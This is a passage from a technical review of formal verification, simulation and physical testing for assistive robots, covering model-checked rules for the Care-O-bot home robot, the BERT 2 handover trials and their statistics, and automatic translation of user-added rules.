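4. If the resident makes that choice and the robot at some point selects the kitchen rule, it eventually selects the rule and then reaches the kitchen. G((choice = kitchen ∧ F selected = goToKitchen) ⇒ F(selected = goToKitchen ∧ F location = kitchen)). **False.**
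5. If the sofa is occupied, the television is on and the flag for watching television together has been false for 60 minutes, the robot eventually makes its offer at the sofa. G((sofaOccupied ∧ tvOn ∧ ¬watchTV ∧ minutesFalse = 60) ⇒ F(location = sofa ∧ says watchTogether)). **False.**
6. If the robot starts to raise its tray, the physical tray eventually goes up and the internal flag later records this. G(running raiseTray ⇒ F(physicalTray = raised ∧ F trayFlag = raised)). **True.**
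7. If the robot is running the kitchen rule, is not moving its tray, and the conditions for the fridge warning become true, it is no longer running the kitchen rule in the next state. G((running goToKitchen ∧ ¬trayMoving ∧ open ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ X ¬running goToKitchen). **True.**

The first two properties differ only in whether the robot has already selected the warning. Property 1 fails because the doorbell may keep the robot busy with higher-priority rules. Property 2 passes because nothing can interrupt the warning once the robot has selected it. The fault therefore lies in getting the warning started. (These two verdicts would also fit a robot that never selected the warning at all, since property 2 would then pass automatically. Dixon says that the researchers also stepped through the model interactively to see whether it behaved as they expected.)

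Properties 3 and 4 make the same comparison for an instruction to go to the kitchen, but here selecting the rule does not guarantee that the robot gets there. The rule has priority 40 and can be interrupted, so the robot may never start the trip or may abandon it on the way. The offer to watch television has the same two problems and an even lower priority.

Property 6 passes because the robot cannot abandon the tray movement. The "physical tray" in the formula is still a variable, which the model sets to "raised" when the robot gives the command, so the proof does not cover the motor. Property 7 passes because the fridge warning has a higher priority than an interruptible trip to the kitchen. The property does not guarantee that the warning comes next, because the doorbell may also be ringing.

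Dixon acknowledges that most of these properties concern how the rules work, and that properties based on the robot's requirements would be better. Properties 1, 3 and 5 come closest to what a resident would want from the robot, and all three failed.

### Why the earlier proofs did not carry over

Dixon and colleagues report that they could not prove any of the four properties from the 2014 Brahms model. They give results for two of them, the instruction to go to the kitchen and the offer to watch television. The earlier proofs still hold for the 2014 model, in which the doorbell never rang.

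The wider environment may not be the only cause of the failures. The earlier model also left out priorities and interruptions, so the new model changed both the house and the robot.

Freeing the sensors and adding priorities probably had their effect together. According to Dixon and colleagues, the earlier environment could trigger only one rule at a time. Priorities make no difference in that case, so adding them to the earlier model might have left every verdict unchanged. The narrow scenario had made an incomplete model of the robot look adequate. Separating the two causes would require checking the earlier resident with priorities added and the free sensors with priorities removed, but the paper reports neither check.

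The paper's explanation, that higher-priority rules can run first or interrupt, doesn't seem to fit the medicine property, which concerns only the robot's belief that the medicine is due. The rule that sets the "medicine due" flag has the highest priority, so no other rule can keep it from running. The cause may be how the model treats the time of day. In Gainer's generated model, the time takes a random value at each step, so some runs never return to a time before 5 p.m. If the robot has already cleared the flag in such a run, it never sets it again. The paper doesn't describe how the handwritten model treats the time of day, so this is only a possibility.

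### A failing run, constructed by hand

Dixon and colleagues ran NuSMV with counterexamples switched off, so the published output consists of verdicts and running times, and their explanations for the verdicts are predictions. A verdict of "false" confirms that some run breaks the property, but not that the predicted reason is correct.

The following failing run for property 1 is constructed from the rules that Gainer lists and is not output from NuSMV:

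1. The fridge door is open, the robot has not given the warning, and someone is pressing the doorbell.
2. The robot can either record the ring (priority 80) or give the fridge warning (60). It records the ring.
3. Recording the ring sets a flag that makes the doorbell announcement (70) eligible. The person is still pressing the bell.
4. The robot can now record the ring again, announce the doorbell or give the fridge warning. It records the ring again, and step 4 repeats for ever.

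In this run the robot never mentions the fridge. It never says "Doorbell" either, because recording a ring has priority over announcing one. If the bell paused between rings, the robot could announce it, which is closer to the paper's explanation, but the robot might still never give the fridge warning.

A stuck sensor could plausibly produce the run in which the doorbell rings for ever, even though no visitor would. A ring is recorded if the doorbell's power reading has been above 1 at some point in the last 10 seconds, so a reading stuck above 1 would have the same effect as endless ringing. If the robot follows the rules as Gainer describes them, this one fault would stop fridge warnings, medicine reminders and responses to instructions, since all of these have priorities below 80.

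Property 1 also fails on some days when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose that a visitor rings once, and that someone opens the fridge while the robot is dealing with the doorbell and closes it before the robot has finished. The robot gives no warning because the door is already shut. The property still requires one, because the door was open for a moment. (The actual rule waits until the door has been open for more than 30 seconds, but the model leaves out waits of 60 seconds or less.)

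### Fairness assumptions

Fairness assumptions can rule out the endless ringing of the doorbell. Dixon describes their usual form, in which anything requested infinitely often is granted infinitely often. Modellers can make such assumptions about the environment as well as the robot.

The assumption F G ¬bell means that from some moment on the doorbell stays silent. The modeller checks (F G ¬bell) ⇒ property 1 instead of property 1 alone. Runs with endless ringing no longer count as failures, because they don't satisfy the assumption.

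The weaker assumption G F ¬bell, that the bell is silent again and again, isn't enough, although it sounds more like a real doorbell. The bell could fall silent whenever the robot is busy and ring whenever the robot is about to choose its next rule. But F G ¬bell, that the bell eventually stops for good, is stronger than necessary because it rules out a bell that rings once a week for ever. The robot needs repeated gaps in the ringing that are long enough for it to finish with the doorbell and choose something else.

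Neither assumption rescues property 1, because the run with the briefly open fridge includes only one ring. Assuming that the door stays open until the robot has given its warning would remove that run, but it would also exclude most of the times when people open a fridge. It makes more sense to change the property so that closing the door also counts as a good outcome:

G((open ∧ ¬alerted) ⇒ F(¬open ∨ (location = living room ∧ F says fridgeOpen)))

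With this change, the property should hold if the bell eventually goes silent for good (F G ¬bell). The robot then eventually clears the doorbell flag, and no other rule with a priority above 60 can keep recurring while the fridge warning is eligible. The robot therefore selects the warning unless someone closes the fridge door first, and property 2 guarantees that the robot finishes it. This argument is based on the listed rules, and the paper doesn't report checking it.

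The instruction to go to the kitchen needs more assumptions. The robot keeps the instruction until after it has reached the kitchen, so a single interruption only delays the trip. For the robot never to arrive, something must keep getting in the way:

| Assumption | Runs it excludes | How it could be false in the house |
|---|---|---|
| The doorbell leaves long enough gaps | Endless ringing | The sensor sticks |
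| Fridge warnings leave enough time for the trip | The robot abandons every attempt to give another warning | The door stays open and the trip takes too long |
| Eligible rules with equal priority all get a turn | The robot always selects another rule with priority 40 | The software always tries the rules in the same order |

The second assumption depends on the robot waiting 300 seconds before it repeats its warning that the fridge door is open. That should be enough time for it to drive to the kitchen. In a model without the wait, one open door could occupy the robot for ever in some runs. Dixon and colleagues do not describe how they modelled this wait.

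The third depends on how the robot breaks ties, and eight of its rules have priority 40. According to Dixon and colleagues, the software loads rules of equal priority in a random order and runs the first eligible one. If that order stays fixed, one rule could lose every tie. Their model uses a single fixed order because Dixon found that covering every possible tie would make the model grow exponentially. She also reports learning later that rules with equal priority can interrupt each other, which the model does not allow. The model therefore covers more of what can happen in the house than the earlier one, but it leaves out some things the robot can do. Correcting the model would probably not change the seven verdicts, because the two rules in properties 2 and 6 are uninterruptible, property 7 concerns a rule with a higher priority, and the other four properties already fail.

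If the property passed with all three assumptions, verification would guarantee that the robot goes to the kitchen when told, provided that the doorbell leaves gaps, the fridge warnings leave time for the trip and tied rules get their turns. Each condition would need evidence from the house or the robot's software. An assumption that contains "eventually" is also hard to test, because the bell might still stop however long it has been ringing. A person could check a condition such as "the bell never rings for more than a minute at a time" in a real house, but the model would need a clock to express it.

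### False alarms and missed failures

The instruction to go to the sofa has the same priority as the kitchen instruction and is also interruptible, but it can fail without an endless series of events. In another constructed run, the resident sends the robot to the sofa while the fridge door is open. The robot abandons the trip, gives its warning and cancels the instruction. Its display then offers only "go to the kitchen" and "wait here". The robot never reaches the sofa unless another rule happens to take it there.

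This may be deliberate, since the robot asks for a new instruction afterwards. In that case the property was wrong, because the actual requirement allows a fridge warning to replace an instruction. Otherwise, the rules contain a fault. The run could not occur in the 2014 Brahms model, where one rule could not interrupt another, and the sofa property passed there. Dixon warns that flags need care when rules can be interrupted. The one bug she reports was a wrongly set flag, which the researchers found by reading the rules.

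A model checker usually returns one failing run at a time, so an endlessly ringing doorbell could hide a case like this. If the modeller adds an assumption about the bell and repeats the check, the next counterexample may be more useful. False alarms take time to handle, but the modeller can see each one and decide what to do about it, whereas the checker never reports a failure that the model excludes.

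It is therefore usually safer to start with free sensors and add restrictions one at a time than to start with a narrow scenario. The assumption that "the doorbell eventually stops" is then part of the formula, where another person can question it. The Brahms models made a much stronger assumption, that the doorbell never rings, by leaving out the event, which a reader could easily overlook. Free sensors are less useful if nearly every property a resident cares about fails on absurd runs and nobody has time to examine those runs.

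### Actions that always succeed

The sensors can change freely, but the robot's actions always succeed, as they did in the Brahms models. Dixon explains that driving to the living room, speaking a sentence and setting flags each take one step in the model. The robot can therefore abandon a rule between steps but not partway through a drive, so property 7 does not show that a moving robot would stop when the fridge warning became eligible.

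The model also limits how the resident can respond. In the published diagram of the fridge rule, the run splits after the warning into one branch for each of the two options on the display. No branch covers a resident who ignores the display, and the model has no variable for whether anyone hears the warning.

If the model allowed a drive to fail, one of the three positive verdicts would change. The fridge rule makes the robot finish driving before it speaks, so if a chair blocked the way and the drive never finished, the robot would not give the warning and property 2 would fail. The robot would not respond to the doorbell either, because the rule is uninterruptible. Assuming that every drive eventually succeeds would restore the property, but the evidence for that assumption would have to come from watching the robot drive.

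## A handover estimated by model, simulation and physical trial

The Care-O-bot models assume that every action succeeds, which physical trials can test. In *An Assurance-based Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) estimated how often another robot succeeds in handing an object to a person. They calculated the success rate with a probabilistic model checker and measured it both in a physics simulator and in trials with volunteers. The first model gave a success rate of 99.9995%, but in the trials 88 of 100 handovers succeeded.

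The robot, BERT 2, is a humanoid upper body at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The handover is part of a manufacturing task in which the robot and a person assemble a table together, but a home robot that fetches things would need the same skill.

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between coverage and realism across the three methods. A model checker covers every run of a model, but the model has to be simple. A simulator can run the robot's actual control code and include weights, joints and friction, but it covers only the runs that someone has time to simulate. Physical trials are the most realistic but cover the fewest runs.

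Webster and colleagues use the methods to check one another. When two methods give different results for a requirement, the researchers look for a mistake in a model of the system, in the formalisation of the requirement, or in a software tool. They correct it and compare again until the results agree. A revised version of the study, *A corroborative approach to verification and validation of human–robot teams* (2019), calls this corroborative verification and validation.

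### The task and its three checks

The person signals to BERT 2 to begin. The robot picks up a nearby object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person replies, and an operator passes the reply to the robot by pressing a key. The person then looks at the object and pulls on it gently, while the robot makes three checks:

- **Gaze.** A motion-tracking system measures the position and direction of the person's head, as a rough indication of whether they are looking at the object.
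- **Pressure.** Changes in the position of the robot's fingers indicate whether the person is taking the weight.
- **Location.** The motion-tracking system measures whether the person's hand is on the object.

The robot should let go only if all three checks pass within a time limit. Requiring all three makes the robot less likely to let go too early but more likely to refuse someone who is ready. If each check is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, a ready person passes all three on a single reading with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86, so the robot would wrongly hold on about one time in seven.

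The main requirement is that at least 95% of handovers should succeed in a factory (requirement 1a) and at least 60% in a research laboratory (1b). The researchers began with this requirement because a success rate can show differences between methods that a yes/no verdict would not.

### The first model: 99.9995%

The formal model is about 300 lines of code for the probabilistic model checker PRISM and has nine modules. Four represent the person (their decisions, gaze, pull and hand position), four represent the robot (its decisions and three sensors), and one keeps time in tenths of a second. Requirement 1a is written as P(F handoverSuccessful) ≥ 0.95, which means that the handover must eventually succeed with a probability of at least 0.95.

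The researchers had no measurements or manufacturer's figures for the sensors, so they assumed that each one was correct 95% of the time, whether or not the person was ready. They set the probability that the person loses interest to zero and made the person's gaze, pull and hand position always correct. They call this the typical use case, in which the person knows the robot and wants the handover to succeed.

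PRISM returned a success probability of 0.9999948, so the model met both versions of the requirement. The probability is so high because the modelled robot keeps reading its sensors until all three checks pass or 100 seconds have gone by. If, for simplicity, it reads all three together and each round is independent, the probability of failing six rounds in a row is 0.143⁶, or about 8 in a million. The assumed sensor accuracy hardly affects the result, since even with sensors that are correct only 80% of the time, 17 rounds would bring the probability of failure down to about 5 in a million.

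Repeated readings also give the robot more chances to let go at the wrong time. Suppose the person has a hand on the object and is pulling, but is looking elsewhere. Under the same assumptions, the gaze sensor is wrong and the other two are right with probability 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045 per round. Over 20 rounds, the robot would let go at least once with a probability of about 60%. The modelled person never looks away, so the retries improved the success rate in the model without producing any of these false releases.

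### Dropped objects in simulation

The researchers built the simulation with Gazebo, a physics simulator, and ROS, the robot's software framework. It ran BERT 2's own control code with a simplified human head and hand. In early runs, the object sometimes fell as the robot grasped or carried it, an event the PRISM model did not include.

The formal requirement they first checked in simulation, like their model, did not account for the robot dropping the object. The check started only when the sensors reported that the person was ready, and then tested whether the robot released the object. If the object fell earlier, the run could end without triggering the check. The researchers rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the object and to record a failure if the object leaves the robot's hand too soon.

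With the new check, 80 of 100 simulated handovers succeeded. Dropped objects were the main reason for the difference from PRISM's figure. The PRISM model in effect had a drop rate of zero, while the rate in simulation was 20%. To find out which was closer, the researchers had the physical robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, and it dropped the object three times. The simulator, which used default or placeholder values for weights, materials and joint limits, had produced too many drops.

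Finding the event was still more useful than getting its rate right. The researchers learned from the simulator what to measure, and the 100 grasps took little effort compared with trials involving people.

### One hundred handovers with ten volunteers

Ten adults took part, and each did ten recorded handovers. Four were postdoctoral roboticists, three were robotics students, one was a robotics entrepreneur, and two had no robotics experience. They received clear instructions and practised until they had completed three handovers in a row. The robot started from a random pose, and the object was always in the same place but in a random orientation.

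The handover succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts. Four volunteers succeeded in all ten of their attempts, three in nine, and the other three in eight, seven and six. The researchers used videos and sensor logs to trace the 12 failures to three causes. The robot dropped the object twice. In seven handovers it did not detect the pull, which they attributed to volunteers pulling more gently than usual. In the remaining three, the motion-tracking system briefly lost the object and recorded it in the wrong place, so the robot had the wrong position for the person's hand.

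The first simulator produced 80 successes and the physical trials 88, a gap that chance could easily explain. Two sets of 100 independent attempts with the same true success rate would differ by eight or more roughly one time in eight. However, most simulated failures were drops, while ten of the 12 physical failures came from two sensor faults that the simulated sensors did not reproduce. Someone who compared only the totals could have missed this difference and concluded that the simulator was about right.

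The practice sessions suggest that the rate would be lower for beginners, such as a visitor who takes a cup from a home robot without any practice. Each volunteer needed between three and six practice handovers, for a total of 48. Seven volunteers needed more than three, so each of them must have failed at least once. At most 41 of the 48 practice handovers (85%) therefore succeeded, and possibly far fewer.

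### How much 100 trials can establish

The observed success rate of 88% is an estimate. If the 100 trials are independent and have the same chance of success, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 80% to 93%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated studies. The factory requirement of 95% is above this interval. A robot with a true success rate of 95% would have about a 0.4% chance of failing 12 or more of 100 trials.

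However, the trials did not involve 100 different people. Someone who pulls gently in one handover is likely to pull gently in the next, so a second result from the same person adds less information than a result from a new person. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, similarly warns that shared equipment, shared operators and continuous operation can make trials correlated.

Webster and colleagues considered whether they could treat the trials as independent. They found no significant effect of robotics experience on the number of successes (p = 0.682) and no significant trend in human-related failures from the first test to the tenth (p = 0.541). Neither test measures differences between individuals. Two people with the same experience can pull with different force, even if neither improves with practice.

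If every volunteer had the same 88% chance of success in each handover, the variance of the ten published scores should be about 1.06. The actual variance is 1.96, nearly twice as large, although with so few people the difference could be due to chance (p is about 0.05). If the ratio is right, the 100 trials contain about as much information as 54 independent ones. Treating each volunteer's score as one observation gives an interval of about 78% to 98%. This calculation is crude because no score can exceed ten, but the wider interval includes 95%.

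The trials therefore do not support the claim that the robot meets the factory requirement. How strongly they count against it depends on whether the claim is about these ten people or people in general. The uncertainty does not affect the conclusion for the laboratory requirement, because all these intervals lie well above 60%.

Neither interval accounts for who took part or what they did. All the volunteers were trained, cooperative adults who reported no disability that would affect the task. The researchers describe the result as a success rate within a set of constraints, not an overall success rate. Testing more volunteers of the same kind would narrow the interval, but it would still not apply to a distracted person or someone with weak hands.

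### Retuning the simulator

The researchers then calibrated the simulator to match their measurements. They replaced the placeholder values for weights, materials and joint limits with more realistic estimates. They set the simulated tracking system to report an arbitrary location for the object in 3.1% of readings, the rate observed in the trials. They could not recover the volunteers' exact pulling forces from the recordings, so they lowered the minimum simulated pull from 5 newtons to 1 newton by trial and error until about the right share of pulls went undetected.

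They ran 500 simulated handovers with the new settings, and 439 succeeded, or 87.8%. The failure rates for each cause were also similar:

| Cause of failure | Physical trials | Retuned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Object dropped | 2 of 100 (2.0%) | 8 of 499 (1.6%) |
| Pull not detected | 7 of 98 (7.1%) | 32 of 491 (6.5%) |
| Hand position wrong | 3 of 98 (3.1%) | 21 of 491 (4.2%) |
| Gaze not detected | 0 of 98 | 0 of 491 |
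| Control program crashed | 0 of 100 | 1 of 500 (0.2%) |

The new crash happened in one run, when the control code could not connect to the software that plans the arm's movements within the allotted time and had no instructions for dealing with that error. The researchers say the crash might be an effect of running the simulator on a busy computer and might never happen on the physical robot, but that further physical trials could not rule it out completely.

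If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. When each trial fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The crash did not occur in 100 physical trials, which gives an upper bound of 3% on its rate, fifteen times the simulator's rate of 0.2%. If the true rate is 0.2%, there is about an 82% chance of no crash in 100 trials, and it would take about 1,500 trials to have a 95% chance of observing one. The simulated rate is also uncertain, because one crash in 500 runs is consistent with true rates from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

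Reported bounds can differ slightly because they follow different conventions. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* gives a lower bound of 83.2% on the success rate, while the 3/n rule gives 85%. The 83.2% figure is lower because it is the lower end of a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end.

The bound is demanding for a robot in daily use. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 handovers fails, testers would need about 3,000 independent handovers without a failure. At ten handovers a day, a household would take 300 days to produce that many, all involving the same few people.

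### Revising the formal model

After measuring the sensors, the researchers put the new error rates into the PRISM model. The success probability stayed at 99.9995% because the modelled robot could still retry. They then noticed that they had measured error rates per handover, but the model applied them to each reading within a handover. The robot had failed to detect the pull in seven of 98 trial handovers, a pressure error rate of 7.1%. In the model, the next reading would almost certainly correct such an error.

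They changed the model so that each sensor gives one result per handover, and the success probability fell to 90.0%. Two smaller corrections followed:

| Change to the model | Success probability |
|---|---|
| Original, with each sensor assumed 95% accurate | 99.9995% |
| Measured error rates, still applied to every reading | 99.9995% |
| One result per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Dropped objects added, at 2% | 88.2% |
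| Control-program crash added, at 0.2% | 88.0% |

The largest correction was to the original model's assumption that successive errors are independent, not to the accuracy of individual readings. A person who pulls too gently can keep pulling too gently. This persistence showed up in the trials and accounts for nearly ten percentage points of the twelve-point difference between the original model and the physical result. Better sensor specifications from the manufacturer would not have revealed it unless they described how errors persist over time.

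The revised model is a sensible correction, but it overcorrects by ruling out retries altogether. The physical robot may recover from some errors within a handover. Those brief errors would not appear among the 12 failures, so the revised model counts them as correct readings. The model can still reproduce the overall rate in the same conditions, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a longer time limit would help, because extra time in the model cannot change a sensor's result.

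### Why the three figures agree

The final figures are 88.0% from PRISM, 87.8% from the simulator and 88.0% from the trials. Webster and colleagues give the average as 87.9% ± 0.1%. They conclude that the robot meets the laboratory requirement but not the factory one, and that the agreement between the three methods gives more confidence than the trials alone would.

Much of the agreement is built in. The PRISM result can be reproduced on a pocket calculator by multiplying the probabilities of avoiding each failure:

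(91/98) × (95/98) × (98/100) × (499/500) = 0.880

The first three factors come from the trials and the fourth from the simulator. Almost any correct model with these inputs and this structure would give a figure close to 88%, because the inputs describe the 12 failures that reduced the physical rate to 88%.

The match to one decimal place is partly luck. Without the crash, the model gives 88.2%, slightly above the trials, because it treats the two sensor errors as independent and so allows both to occur in the same handover, which never happened in the trials. Including the crash, which also never happened in the trials, lowers the result by 0.2 percentage points to 88.0%.

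The simulator is less directly tied to the trial data, because its failures come from simulated forces and positions as well as from a set probability. But it was still tuned to match the trials. Even a perfect simulator would usually have differed from them by two or three percentage points, because 100 trials and 500 runs both involve chance. The researchers acknowledge that the close match "slightly overestimates the true accuracy of the simulator" and point to larger errors in the rates for individual causes. Their caveat concerns the size of the errors, but reusing the trial data would be a problem even if every rate matched perfectly.

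The "± 0.1%" describes how close the three figures are to one another, not the uncertainty about the robot, which comes mainly from the trials. Even if the trials were independent, their 95% interval around 88% would run from about 80% to 93%. PRISM's many decimal places do not reduce that uncertainty. The pressure error rate alone, seven in 98, has a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 14%, and putting those two values into the revised model gives success rates of about 91% and 82%.

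The process produced knowledge that trials alone might have missed. Comparing PRISM with the simulator revealed the dropped objects, and comparing PRISM with the trials revealed that errors persist between readings. The simulator also exposed a crash that the control code could not handle. The researchers learnt much more from these disagreements and unexpected events than from the final agreement.

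### Requirements 2 to 8

The researchers tested seven more requirements without trying to make the methods agree. For each requirement, the table shows how many tests passed out of those in which it applied, and the probability that PRISM calculated.

| Requirement | Trials | Simulator | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Do not hand over if the person is not ready | No test | 53 of 53 | 1.0 |
| 3. Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 0.880 |
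| 4. Reach a decision within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 1.0 |
| 5. Always time out, release or decide not to release | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 0.998 |
| 6. Do not close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 7. Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| 8. Move the hand at under 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | No test | Not modelled |

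Requirement 2 matters most if the object is heavy, hot or breakable, and the evidence for it is weaker than it appears in the table. The volunteers were ready in all 100 trials, so the trials did not test it. The 3/n rule gives no bound either, because n counts only trials in which the person was not ready, and there were none. In PRISM the person's gaze, pull and hand position are always correct once the person responds, so the waiting robot never encounters someone who is not ready. The researchers also set the rate of false "ready" readings to zero because they had observed none, although the trials gave them no chance to observe one.

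The simulated person was also ready in every run, but the simulator recorded 53 passes because the check defined "ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready". The number 53 equals the 32 undetected pulls plus the 21 wrong hand positions in the same set of runs, so the passes were most likely cases in which the sensors were wrong and the robot held on to the object. They show that the control code follows the sensor readings, but not that the robot holds on when a person really is looking away.

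The same definition explains the perfect simulated score for requirement 3. Once the sensors report that the person is ready, the robot releases the object, and sensor errors no longer count as failures. In the trials, the researchers judged by eye whether the volunteer was ready, so the ten sensor errors did count. PRISM's figure also includes dropped objects and crashes. The three results therefore measure different things. Webster and colleagues noticed the problem with the simulated check and say that a fuller test would need a different check.

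For requirement 4, PRISM reports 1.0 although the model includes the crash, because the formula applies only once all three sensors have passed. A robot that crashes before then satisfies it automatically. The simulator's check counted the crash as a failure. Requirement 5 does not have the sensor condition, so PRISM reports 0.998.

Testing Requirement 7 revealed a real fault. The robot sometimes exceeded its restricted speed when reset, in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulated runs. (The text reporting the trial results gives 78 violations, but the table and the stated pass rate of 0.8 show that 78 is the number of passes.) The researchers recommend a speed limit on reset to avoid dangerous collisions. This is probably the best example of agreement in the study, because they had not tuned the simulator to reproduce speeding, although they had changed its joint speed limits. Both methods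 found the same defect, though the two rates, 20% and 13%, are not especially close.

The PRISM model has no distances or speeds, so it cannot express requirements 6 to 8. The 2016 version reported a probability of 0.925 for requirement 6, on a robot without a proximity sensor, but in the revised version the researchers say they could not model it. The physical evidence for requirement 6 comes from only 25 tests, so by the 3/n rule the failure rate could be up to about 12%. The physical checks of requirements 6 to 8 also relied on BERT 2's own sensors. An error in those sensors could affect both the robot's behaviour and the record used to judge it, and the researchers recommend independent sensors for real assessments.

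### What fresh data would add

In a proposal for testing driverless cars, Schwammberger and colleagues, who include two members of the BERT 2 team, distinguish two senses of "corroborate". The word can mean only that two pieces of evidence agree or, in the philosopher Karl Popper's stronger sense, that a claim has survived a serious attempt to refute it. They place the BERT 2 study in the weaker category and propose looking for tests that meet the stronger standard, for instance at the limits of a proof's assumptions.

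A stronger test of BERT 2 would begin by freezing the simulator and the PRISM model. The researchers would record their predictions, including the rate for each cause of failure, and then recruit new volunteers of the same kinds to do the same task. The results would show whether the tuned settings described more than the first ten volunteers. With ten new volunteers, the interval would still be wide, so the test could reveal a true rate of 70% but could not distinguish 88% from 85%.

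The researchers could test more by using a heavier object, recruiting people with no practice, or asking volunteers to look away just before the robot lets go. Having volunteers look away would be the first physical test of requirement 2. Webster and colleagues warn that failure rates measured under one set of constraints will not necessarily hold under another. The prediction for an unpractised person might well be wrong, but the size of the error would show how far the models can be trusted outside the laboratory.

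Simulation can also contribute to an estimate without having to match the trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, pair each physical trial with a simulation of the same situation. The average difference between the two measures the simulator's bias, and they use it to correct the average of a much larger set of simulations:

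estimated real rate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

In an invented example, a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 100 situations tested both physically and in simulation, it succeeds 88 times physically and 81 times in simulation. Adding the difference of 7 percentage points to the 80% gives an estimate of 87%. This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator's 80% is wrong, provided that the 100 situations are a random sample of the situations of interest. The method also produces a confidence interval that is valid for a small number of trials. In experiments with robot arms, it achieved similar intervals with 20–25% fewer physical trials. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine a similar correction with intervals that stay valid if testers check the results after every trial and choose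 when to stop.

These gains depend on the simulator failing in the same situations as the robot. In one case that Badithela and colleagues tried, the simulation differed too much from reality and gave no advantage over physical trials alone. BERT 2's retuned simulator would probably have a similar problem. It produces about the right number of tracking errors, but it misplaces the object at random moments, so its errors would rarely coincide with those in the paired physical trials. The simulator would also have to stay fixed, because tuning it on the same pairs would hide some of the bias that the pairs are meant to measure.

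Pairing a handover is harder than pairing a movement the robot makes alone, because the simulator must reproduce what the person did. For BERT 2, the most important quantity would be how hard each volunteer pulled, which the researchers could not recover from their recordings. A force sensor inside the object would have measured it.

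## A home robot whose users add rules after verification

The proofs about the Care-O-bot and the success rates for BERT 2 each describe one version of a robot. But users can add rules to the Care-O-bot, and nobody has verified the robot with those rules added. In *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference*, Koay, Webster and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people to teach it new rules and tested a program that warns when a new rule conflicts with an old one.

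Suppose a verifier has proved Dixon's example of a safety property, that the robot lowers its tray only when the tray is empty. The default rule for lowering the tray first checks that it is empty. The resident's daughter then teaches the robot to go to the sofa and lower its tray whenever her mother sits down there. If the new rule commands the tray directly, without this check, the robot can lower it with a cup of tea on it. The new rule makes the property false without any change to the house, the property itself or the old rules.

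Widening the scenario only adds runs, but a new rule can also remove them, because the robot may now follow it where it used to follow another rule. Old failures can disappear and new ones appear, so in general the model must be checked again. Some results should hold whatever rule is added, including the three passes in Dixon and colleagues' model, which depend only on the old rules' priorities and interruption settings.

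### Translating the rules automatically

Checking again is slow if people have to rebuild the model by hand. In a questionnaire that Gainer reprints, Webster recalled that the manual translations of the Care-O-bot's rules took several weeks and were prone to errors. By the time they were finished, the Hertfordshire team had added more rules. Gainer, Dixon and colleagues (2017), in *CRutoN*, present a program that translates a set of rules into input for NuSMV automatically. Gainer's dissertation describes three steps:

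1. CRutoN reads the rules from the robot's database, along with two files written by the user. One file lists the forms of wording that rules can take, such as "Time is between … and …". The other specifies what to extract from each form, for instance that the first blank is a start time.
2. It converts the rules into an intermediate form, which lists the variables and gives each rule's conditions, actions, priority and settings. Other programs could translate this form for other model checkers.
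3. It writes the NuSMV model. Besides the variables from the rules, the model records which rule is running, which action the robot has reached, which rule to return to afterwards and, if any rule depends on it, the time of day.

CRutoN must also handle spelling mistakes. Gainer's lists of conditions and actions contain both "AnswerDoorBell" and "AnserDoorBell" for the same flag. If the model treated them as two flags, clearing one would leave the other set. CRutoN can prompt the user about similar names or merge them automatically when their similarity exceeds a chosen threshold. Automatic merging could wrongly combine two different sensors, such as "bedroom 1 door" and "bedroom 2 door".

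The user still decides which variables belong to the environment, using a setting in the second file that marks them as external to the robot. In the model, these variables can take any value at each step. The other variables taken from the rules change only when a rule assigns them a value.

The setting that marks conditions as external applies to a form of wording, not to an individual sensor, which could cause trouble when people add rules. In Gainer's files, the form of "Television Wattage > 10" is marked as external, while conditions ending in "is true" count as the robot's own flags. But the house software also infers some values from its sensors, such as "Preparing meal", an example given by Koay and colleagues. If a new rule contained the condition "Preparing meal is true", CRutoN would treat it as a flag for the robot's rules to set. If no rule set it, its value would stay the same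 throughout each run of the model, so the resident would be either always cooking or never cooking in that run.

Gainer's model also assumes a single occupant. One variable records which sofa seat is occupied, if any, so the model cannot represent two occupied seats at once. This does not affect the default offer to watch television, which requires only one occupied seat. But if a user added a rule for visitors that required two occupied seats, it could run in the house and never in the model.

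For the original rules, the user had to help CRutoN only once, with a rule that had no conditions. The default settings left out conditions such as "open for more than 30 seconds", and the generated model had about an eighth as many possible states as the handwritten one, counting states that no run reaches. With those conditions included, it was about twice as large as the handwritten model. Gainer also tried a newer set of rules from Hertfordshire and could describe every new form of wording in the two files.

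Webster rated the automation 9.5 out of 10 and expected to use CRutoN when residents began adding their own rules. The tool would translate the new rules, recheck all the requirements and warn the resident of any problem. He noted that without an expert present, it would have to make a "best guess" where it now prompts the user for an answer. If it guessed wrong, the proof could be about a model that doesn't match the robot, and the resident would have no way of noticing.

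### When one rule blocks another

With TEACHME, the teaching system that Koay and colleagues used, the user specifies what the robot should do and then when it should do it. A user might send the robot to the kitchen entrance, type "The kettle is on, are you making tea?" for it to say, and choose the kettle being on as the trigger. After the user reviews the rule and presses a button, TEACHME adds it to the robot's database. The simple version of the interface doesn't let users set priorities, so every new rule gets the same priority.

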